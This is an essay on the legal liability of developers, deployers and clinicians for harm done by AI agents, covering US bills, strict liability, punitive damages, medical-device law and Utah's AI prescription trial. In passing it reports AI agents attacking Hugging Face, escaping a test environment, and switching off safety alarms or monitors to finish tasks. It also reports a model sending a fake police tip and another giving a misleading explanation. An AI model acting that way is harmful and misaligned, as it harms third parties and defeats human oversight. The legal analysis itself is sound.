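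Many scholars reject the premise. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin, who argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and Ryan Calo, who saw little gain in pretending that robots have intentions. The Hugging Face case supports the critics so far, because people could tell that the 1,200 agents were OpenAI's without working out whether they were one actor or many.

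Another problem is that an A-corp with few assets would be judgment-proof, and its owners might prefer it that way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had allegedly divided a fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not let an injured pedestrian reach the owner's personal assets. Arbel and colleagues would allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the victim would then be back to proving negligence.

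Another weakness of the certificate is that an agent breaking into a stranger's network is unlikely to present it. The certificate works well for contracts and for equipment that refuses unsigned commands, as a hospital pump could.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, suggests a more modest change: giving agents legal duties without making them persons. LawAI wants developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their users. At present, telling an agent not to break the law means almost nothing, because the law places duties on persons and agents are not persons. Giving agents duties could also help with Ramakrishnan's objection to vicarious liability, since a court could judge the agent's act against its duty.

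A bill before Congress, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, CyberScoop reports, though the bill is mainly about letting people use their chosen agents on large online platforms. The requirement would help the target of a reputational attack find someone to sue, but it would not decide how to divide the blame between the operator and the developer.

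### Dividing fault between developer, deployer and user

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so there was little liability to divide between developer and deployer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act counts a developer that uses its own system as a deployer too.

Hospital cases are more complicated because several parties can share the fault. Suppose an AI agent causes an overdose that does $10 million of harm, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for training the agent poorly, 30% to the hospital for setting the limits too wide and 10% to a nurse who ignored an alarm. The hospital also pays the nurse's share as her employer. If both can pay, the developer pays $6 million and the hospital $4 million.

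If the developer has only $2 million, state law determines who bears the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full damages from the hospital, which then recovers what it can from the developer. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient bears the shortfall.

| | Joint and several liability | Each pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|
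| Developer pays | $2m | $2m |
| Hospital pays | $8m | $4m |
| Patient goes without | $0 | $4m |

The first rule protects the patient and gives hospitals a reason to avoid developers that cannot pay. It can also make the developer less careful, as the research on malpractice reforms suggested. Contracts between the two companies may shift the loss again.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further by making every frontier developer in the chain jointly and severally liable, dividing the cost among them by causal contribution, and exempting deployers and end users. That would simplify matters for the patient. But the hospital chose the limits in this example, and a complete exemption would give it less reason to choose them well unless ordinary negligence claims against it survived.

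A developer's causation defence is weaker when an agent does harm nobody ordered than when a criminal misuses it. LawAI warns that courts may treat a criminal's intentional act as breaking the causal chain to the developer, which would leave the victim to sue somebody with very little money. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided attackers towards a water utility's control network. The developer in such a case can blame the attackers, but when an agent causes harm on its own, the developer has no such wrongdoer to blame.

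### The Senate hearing and the Hawley–Murphy bill

A Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley held the hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying that agents are products, and that whoever makes one recklessly should answer if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. Most of the other Republicans present were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Democrat Andy Kim said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

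Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of what is needed. But LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also saw gaps. He suggested amending the hacking statute so that people could sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack, and he favoured strict liability for deaths and serious injuries from such incidents. A week later, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act in the House would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

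Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced their own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create civil and criminal liability. As 葉 describes it, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

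Accounts of the bill differ on how much fault a developer must have shown. Roll Call, reporting on Hawley's plans just before the announcement, describes liability for reckless design, whereas "should have known" is the language of negligence. Suppose a start-up releases an agent without testing whether it can hack, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The start-up was probably negligent, because a careful developer would have tested. It was reckless only if it realised there was a serious risk and released the agent anyway. A negligence standard seems reasonable for damages, but prison is a severe penalty for overlooking a test.

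The clause about knowledge would hardly matter for the largest developers, because they know that their models can hack. A case against them would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The dispute would then at least be about what the company did before the test began rather than what somebody intended.

The bill would do little for most people injured by a pump or valve, because it covers only hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorised access. By the same reasoning, an agent with permission to control a valve is not hacking when it opens the valve at the wrong moment. It might be hacking if it got into the separate shut-off system, which the plant had barred it from accessing, and disabled the alarm.

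## Strict liability and punitive damages for AI developers

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer whose agent broke into a hospital's network could still avoid liability by showing that it had reasonable safeguards. Strict liability would remove that defence, so the hospital would only have to prove that the agent caused the harm. US courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Some legal scholars and members of Congress want to extend it to advanced AI.

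### Blasting, tigers and reservoirs

The rule owes much to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. In the United States, a company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the houses it damages, however careful it was. Someone whose tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour is liable even if the fence was excellent. Under the traditional rule for dogs, which many states have since tightened, owners are strictly liable only once they know their particular dog is dangerous.

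A developer that has seen its agent break into other companies' systems during tests resembles the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. This is only an analogy, but following it would tie strict liability to dangers the developer knows about and exempt developers whose models have no such record.

For unusual activities such as blasting, courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. The 1977 edition lists six factors, which courts weigh together. The table shows roughly how they might apply to AI.

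| Factor | Blasting near houses | Agent running a plant's valves | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a high risk of harm? | Yes | Not if limits and shut-offs work | Depends on the task |
| Could the harm be severe? | Yes | Yes, a toxic release | Yes, if it can reach critical systems |
| Does the risk remain despite reasonable care? | Yes | Some of it | Probably |
| Is the activity uncommon? | Yes | Yes, but less so each year | No |
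| Is the place unsuitable? | Yes | Depends who lives nearby | Hardly applies |
| Does the danger outweigh the value? | Depends on the project | Probably not | Disputed |

The Institute's 2010 edition reduces this to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Common use is a serious obstacle to strict liability for AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are adopting AI agents and tools. Supporters can reply that only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. But the Institute's commentary treats sending electricity through wires as a common activity, even though few companies do it, and AI is starting to resemble electricity in this respect.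 Shavell would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since a common activity can be as dangerous as a rare one.

The requirement that reasonable care cannot remove the risk is more useful for distinguishing between AI systems. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard, and the railroad sued the chemical's manufacturer for the cost of the clean-up. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence was an adequate rule. A strict liability claim over the chemical plant's drain valve would probably fail under his reasoning, since a $70,000 limit would have kept the valve shut most of the time. His reasoning would be less of an obstacle to a claim over an agent that escaped a test environment despite extensive precautions.

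Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court denied strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and ground vibrations, not because it frightens animals. If a court called advanced AI abnormally dangerous because developers cannot reliably control it, strict liability would cover a model's attack on a hospital's network but might not cover a tenfold overdose caused by an ordinary dosing error.

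Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are mostly unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. That seems right, at least for claims that rely only on the blasting cases. Most proposals for strict liability therefore ask judges to extend the law or legislatures to change it.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed the fullest proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports his warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and that current law could leave nobody responsible. Stanciuc also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Someone arrested because of such a tip might be unable to name anything a careful developer would have done differently.

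In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, Weil proposes that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for the harm these systems cause whether or not they were careful. His reason is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably do what their developers intend.

Strict liability alone cannot deal with the worst outcomes, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If an AI system killed millions of people, there might be no working court in which to sue. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and argues that the law must make developers pay for creating them before the harm occurs.

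Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation a victim receives. If an AI agent caused a modest injury in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the developer would compensate the victim and also pay an amount that reflected the risk of that catastrophe. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either, because he wants the developer's costs to match the risk it creates.

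The proposal depends on developers preventing small accidents in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely, such as by training their agents more thoroughly. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on accidents that call for such measures. They are well suited to a case where an agent disables a security monitor to finish its task, and much less suited to one where it misreads a decimal point.

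### How large an award would be

Suppose a developer sells agents that manage hospital computer networks, and the agents sometimes switch off safety alarms that get in the way of a task. The developer expects this to cause 20 accidents, each causing $5 million in injuries to patients. The same tendency creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion. These figures are invented, and the formula is a simplified version of Weil's idea.

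If p is the chance of disaster, C its cost, A the amount the developer could pay and n the expected number of smaller accidents, the punitive award in each smaller case is

p(C − A)/n.

The developer could not pay $990 billion of the disaster's cost. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the expected unpaid loss is $990 million, or $49.5 million for each of the 20 accidents. An injured patient would receive $5 million in compensation, and the developer would pay another $49.5 million in punitive damages.

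Now suppose that $60 million of extra training would halve both the number of accidents and the chance of disaster. If the developer owes only compensation, it expects to pay $100 million for the accidents and $10 million for the disaster. Halving these payments would save it $55 million, so it does not pay for the training. With punitive damages, its expected payments rise to $1.1 billion, which equals the total expected harm. The training would then save it $550 million, so it pays for the training.

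The method can fail with a different precaution. For $200 million, the developer could install a filter that prevented all 20 accidents but left the chance of disaster unchanged. The filter would prevent only $100 million of harm, but it would save the developer $1.09 billion in expected damages. Courts would then have no small cases in which to make the developer pay for the remaining risk of disaster.

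The award also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well:

| Chance of disaster | Punitive award per accident | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.95m | About 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $49.5m | 9.9 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $495m | 99 to 1 |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an AI disaster, so two juries hearing different witnesses might award very different amounts. At the highest estimate, the 20 smaller cases would cost the developer $10 billion, which is everything it has. Weil's supporters can fairly answer that leaving the disaster out of the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is also a guess. A regulator could reduce the inconsistency by publishing one estimate for all courts to use.

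### Legal limits on punitive damages

State law is the most immediate barrier to punitive damages. In California, for example, a plaintiff in a tort case generally has to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and many other states cap punitive awards. A legislature could change these rules for AI, but not the limits that the US Supreme Court has found in the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

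One limit on punitive damages is their ratio to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million where the compensation was $1 million, and indicated that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be valid. The award based on a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster might just survive this test, but the one based on a 1 in 100 chance almost certainly would not.

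An earlier case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more favourable to Weil. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages. The defendant had tried to cheat the other side out of oil and gas royalties, and several justices considered the much larger loss the scheme would have caused if it had worked.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes that precedent hard to use. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. It also explained that the potential harm in decisions such as *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the harm from the $1 trillion disaster would fall on people outside the case, and the disaster has not happened. A jury may consider the danger to others when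 it decides how blameworthy the developer's conduct was, but it may not add damages to punish the developer for that danger.

Weil's full award is therefore probably unconstitutional, at least when most of it is for the risk of disaster. A legislature might do better to charge a fee for risky releases or impose a civil penalty after a dangerous incident. The state would collect either one, so no patient would receive ten times her loss. A penalty would still have to satisfy the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, and under either option officials would have to make the same difficult estimate as a jury.

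### The CLAIM Act, the SAFE AI Act and a model bill

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new AI regulations. But few precedents establish who pays for the harm a rogue AI agent causes or how careful its developer has to be. Three proposals would set stricter rules.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | What a victim need not prove |
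|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Lack of reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions of their models against third parties | That the developer intended the action |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Negligence, a defect or a lack of human control |

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as holding developers accountable for harm their agents cause. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That goes further than the Hawley–Murphy bill and would help someone whose injury no known precaution could have prevented.

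The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) is mainly a regulatory bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the draft text on 2 December.

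*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill's liability regime ambitious and describes it as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear example. The tenfold overdose is less clear, because nobody intended the dose but the hospital did intend the model to set doses. A court could read "unintended" either way. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

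The third proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for state legislatures. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide that question using the Restatement's factors. It would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe.

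A catastrophe means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or added up over 12 months. If a frontier model ran infusion pumps in hundreds of hospitals and killed 100 patients within a year, their families could use the bill even though the deaths were separate, but they could not if it killed 99. The first patient's family would not know whether they would end up being able to use it. The bill would not cover a company that had built a small model only for pumps, however many people the model killed.

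Like the institute's product liability bill, this one would rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and would cancel contracts that require a customer to reimburse the developer. It would also override terms that force victims into arbitration. A developer could still deny that its model caused the harm. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication, including those caused by modified versions.

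Frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. Hospitals, plants, universities, cloud providers and ordinary users would be exempt from this form of liability, but not from others. A patient could still sue a hospital for carelessly setting the pump's limits.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and to storing explosives. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. That is a strong reason to stop requiring proof of fault, but victims would still have to prove causation. If a model helped someone develop a biological weapon, which is the institute's own example, victims would have to show that the help made a difference. The developer might answer that the model only supplied information, which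 could bring back the free-speech defence.

A greater weakness is that the bill applies only to harm so large that the developer may be unable to pay. The institute describes such harm as losses no insurer can absorb. By contrast, Weil's proposal would charge developers in small cases, while they still have money.

### Useful systems, misuse and insolvency

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would lead developers to withhold widely useful models. Its supporters can reply that strict liability is partly meant to keep some systems off the market. Posner similarly described it in the tank-car case as an incentive to move, change or reduce dangerous activities. Shavell would use subsidies to preserve activities that benefit outsiders, but governments would struggle to target subsidies at general-purpose models.

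Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make developers pay for harm that users cause with their models. Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses an AI assistant to cause $1 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would have to charge each customer another $100 to cover it, raising a $240 annual subscription to $340. Some people who had never hurt anyone would cancel. The higher price would be justified if customers also paid for all the good the assistant did for others, but they do not.

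Advocates of strict liability answer that criminals rarely have the money to compensate their victims, while developers can check customers, watch for abuse and refuse dangerous requests. But a negligence rule already requires developers to take such steps when they are reasonable. Strict liability adds pressure to find new precautions, but it also makes developers pay for crimes they could not have stopped. Ramakrishnan has the better argument for most misuse, but it is less convincing for rare crimes on the scale of a biological attack, where even a small improvement in security could be worth a great deal.

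The third objection is that strict liability does little to make developers more careful when they cannot pay the full damages. As the earlier accident model showed, negligence can do better in some of these cases. Weil can reply that negligence works only if the court can verify the right level of care, and nobody knows what that level is for a system whose failures researchers do not understand. Weil can also reply that punitive damages in smaller cases would make the developer pay while it still had money. But the Supreme Court's limits would cut the largest awards, so this second reply works better for moderate risks than for the extreme ones that worry Weil most.

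*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI. A single rule would treat a spam filter, a translation program and an agent controlling a chemical plant alike, although only the last resembles blasting. Neither Weil nor the Future of Life Institute wants such a broad rule. Weil limits his proposal to advanced systems, and the institute limits its own by computing power and catastrophic harm. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a huge model that mostly writes essays may threaten a chemical plant's neighbours less than a small one that runs the plant's valves.

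### A rule for autonomous actions

Strict liability for developers might work better if it applied only when an AI system injures a third party by taking an action that no person ordered or approved. Negligence and product liability would continue to govern other cases.

This rule would avoid much of the criticism. Because it would not apply to answers, developers would have no new reason to block useful subjects and little basis for a free-speech defence. They would not be liable under it when a user deliberately told an agent to commit fraud. It also would not cover the man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos, because he was the user and could have set a spending limit. It would cover the girl beside the chemical plant, who had no such choice, and she would no longer have to prove that a safer design existed.

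Courts would have to ignore approvals that nobody had time to consider, or developers could avoid the rule by adding an approval button. Courts would also have to decide which developer pays. The company that sold the finished plant controller is the best choice, since it decided what the model could control. A supplier of a general-purpose model might leave the market if it faced the same liability, as suppliers of implant materials did.

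In medicine, strict liability should be limited further, to injuries that the machine's action added. Some patients will deteriorate whatever a pump does, and others will react badly to a dose that most doctors would have chosen. A developer that had to pay for all of these outcomes would be insuring patients against illness. But disputes over which injuries the machine added could last as long as disputes over negligence do now.

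Financial losses are also hard to recover under strict liability, because the traditional rule for dangerous activities covers physical harm, and agents that break into computers often injure nobody. The rule would not have helped Hugging Face recover what the attack cost it. A statute could let the target of an intrusion claim the costs of investigating it and restoring its systems, but not the profits that the target's customers lost. Developers could then estimate their liability and insure against it, and the victim would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew.

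## Agents in clinical care

Most of the law on medical injuries assumes that a clinician decides how to treat the patient. That assumption still holds when a model displays the wrong infusion rate, because a nurse has to enter it. When a model changes the pump's rate by itself, the patient may have to sue different parties, and federal law may protect the most responsible one from liability.

### When a clinician follows the model's advice

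If a nurse enters a rate that the model displayed and it is ten times the usual one, the patient's claim against her and the hospital is for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. An expert witness would tell the jury what competent nurses do, and saying that the rate came from the model would not help her much. She would have a much better defence if the model had suggested a rate 15% above the usual one and given a plausible reason.

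Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through similar cases in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and concluded that a doctor is legally safest giving standard care, whatever the model recommends. That encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, even when the model is right that an unusual patient needs different treatment. The standard of care can change, though, and once most hospitals rely on a dosing model, ignoring it may come to count as negligence.

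The developer has its own defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient, because the physician knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If the developer told the hospital's physicians that its model sometimes confuses two drug concentrations, a patient would probably lose a claim that the developer should have warned her directly. The doctrine covers only warnings, so she could still claim that the design was defective.

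### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few malpractice cases over AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story about a drug dose. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

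When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not show similar leniency to a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. These judgments were more favorable to doctors who follow AI advice than Price and colleagues' reading of the law would suggest.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

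| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It missed the problem too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Study participants were 17 percentage points more likely to hold a radiologist liable for overlooking a brain bleed when the AI had found it than when no AI was used. Agreeing with the AI gave radiologists little protection unless participants also learned how seldom its all-clear results were wrong. In the brain bleed case, telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. Hospitals therefore have a reason to want error rates published, since a clinician who overrides a model may need them in court.

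Both experiments suggest that clinicians have a legal reason to defer to AI, at least when it recommends standard care or raises an alarm. That weakens human approval as a safeguard, because a nurse who expects a jury to punish her for overruling the pump model may sign orders she doubts.

Participants in online experiments answer alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. A bigger limitation in applying the results to autonomous systems is that a doctor made the final decision in every story, and participants judged only that doctor. The results cannot show whether jurors would blame the hospital or the developer if the model had set the dose, or would excuse everyone because no person chose the dose.

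### When nobody approves the dose

If the model sets the tenfold rate itself, the nurse has not decided the dose. The patient can still bring a malpractice claim over other decisions, such as a physician connecting an unsuitable patient to the system or the nurse ignoring an alarm. If the clinicians all behaved reasonably, the claim fails.

The learned intermediary doctrine also loses its justification, since no physician weighs the risk of each change for the patient. A precedent is *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which a man contracted polio after taking a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. The Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer could not rely on a physician to pass on the warning, because no physician had made an individual decision about him. The manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine.

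An unconscious patient can't act on a warning about an autonomous pump, but the developer could warn the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a man suffered serious complications after robotic prostate surgery. The Washington Supreme Court held that the robot's maker had to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon, partly because the hospital decided who could operate it. The same reasoning would apply to the pump's developer, because a hospital that buys the pump decides which patients it treats and within what limits.

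The hospital also has duties that do not depend on a mistake by any one employee. Pennsylvania's highest court, in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), listed duties to keep equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee care and adopt adequate policies. A hospital that let the model raise a rate tenfold without an alarm might breach one of these duties. But the patient would have to prove carelessness, because US courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, not sellers of devices. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), the Pennsylvania court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant, even though the implant's maker was bankrupt.

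If the hospital set sensible limits and its staff responded promptly, the patient is left with the developer.

### The federal exclusion for software that a clinician can check

Federal law has its own line between advice and action. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

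- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a monitor or diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

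A dose calculator that shows the patient's weight, the drug concentration and the formula can meet all four criteria. A model that reads a blood-pressure monitor and adjusts the pump fails at least three, because it analyses a monitor's signal, makes no recommendation and gives no one anything to review.

Software that proposes a dose is harder to classify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. It does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions are different because a clinician who has to act within minutes has no time to review the software's reasoning.

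This test is stricter than checking whether somebody clicked an approval button. But the FDA looks mainly at what the developer intends the software to do, so a well-documented model could qualify even if nurses on a busy ward approved its orders in four seconds each. An explanation can also mislead, because a language model can cite a guideline that supports its infusion rate without having used that guideline to choose the rate.

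### Preemption and the patient with nobody to sue

FDA review can protect patients but also prevent them from suing. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Supreme Court counts tort duties as state requirements. Federal law therefore displaces, or "preempts", a patient's claim if it relies on a duty that differs from the federal requirements.

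Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through its 510(k) process because it was substantially equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims against Medtronic proceed because the FDA had mainly checked for that equivalence and had not required a particular design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure limit on its label, and the catheter burst. This catheter had premarket approval, for which the FDA examines evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The Supreme Court noted that such a review took about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for 510(k) clearance. It held that federal law preempted Riegel's claims over the catheter's design and label.

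| Status of the software | Likely example | Claims against the developer over design and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from device rules | A dose calculator that shows its reasoning | Open |
| 510(k) clearance | Most current infusion pumps | Mostly open |
| Premarket approval | A new high-risk pump controller | Mostly barred unless the developer broke federal rules |
| On sale without a review it needed | An agent whose developer never applied | Open |

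An autonomous controller might be too new for 510(k) clearance. The FDA could require premarket approval or, if it considered the risk moderate, use De Novo classification, whose effect on tort claims is less settled.

If the FDA approved the controller and it then gave a tenfold overdose, the patient might have no claim against anyone, because the nurse did not choose the dose, the hospital was careful, and *Riegel* protects the developer. A patient hurt by a simple calculator that the FDA never reviewed could sue.

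The Supreme Court argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, while the FDA considers both. That argument is reasonable for risks the agency can measure. But a pump fault that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of harming no one in a trial of 300 patients (0.999^300). If the fault appears after approval, the threat of damages no longer gives the developer much reason to redesign the controller.

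Claims that match a federal requirement survive. The FDA can approve a plan in advance for how an AI device will change, so a patient might win if an update that went beyond the plan injured her. But she would need to find the violation, often before she can see the developer's records. She also could not claim that the developer had deceived the FDA, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

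### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions, a decision that normally needs a doctor's licence. A patient proves her identity online, photographs her pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system also checks a pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs for common conditions and cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

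The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards, and from then on the company's physicians check a monthly sample of 5–10%. The system therefore only proposes renewals in the first phase, and issues them without prior approval after that.

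**Who is liable.** Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, pointed out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Suppose that in the second phase the system renews a blood thinner for a woman with a new ulcer, and she bleeds severely. The agreement does not waive her right to sue. She could sue Doctronic, the obvious defendant, and the physician whose name is on the prescription, even though that physician never saw her case. The pharmacist, who knows that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician, might be a third defendant.

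The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an accountable practitioner behind every order and says that licensing standards still apply. But under the signed agreement, the state will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber if they have no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue them for malpractice, though they might argue that they had no relationship with the patient. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said it was unclear whether the company would have the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has, mostly because nobody had yet asked the courts to decide.

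Doctronic's terms of service would have left the woman with very little compensation. They ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, as California's highest court did in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), but a waiver could still discourage patients from suing. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

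Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI. The state requires companies in its trials to either buy such insurance or self-insure. A start-up that self-insures must pay claims from its own assets, so a few serious injuries could leave it unable to pay damages.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial, which they had learned about only after it began. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

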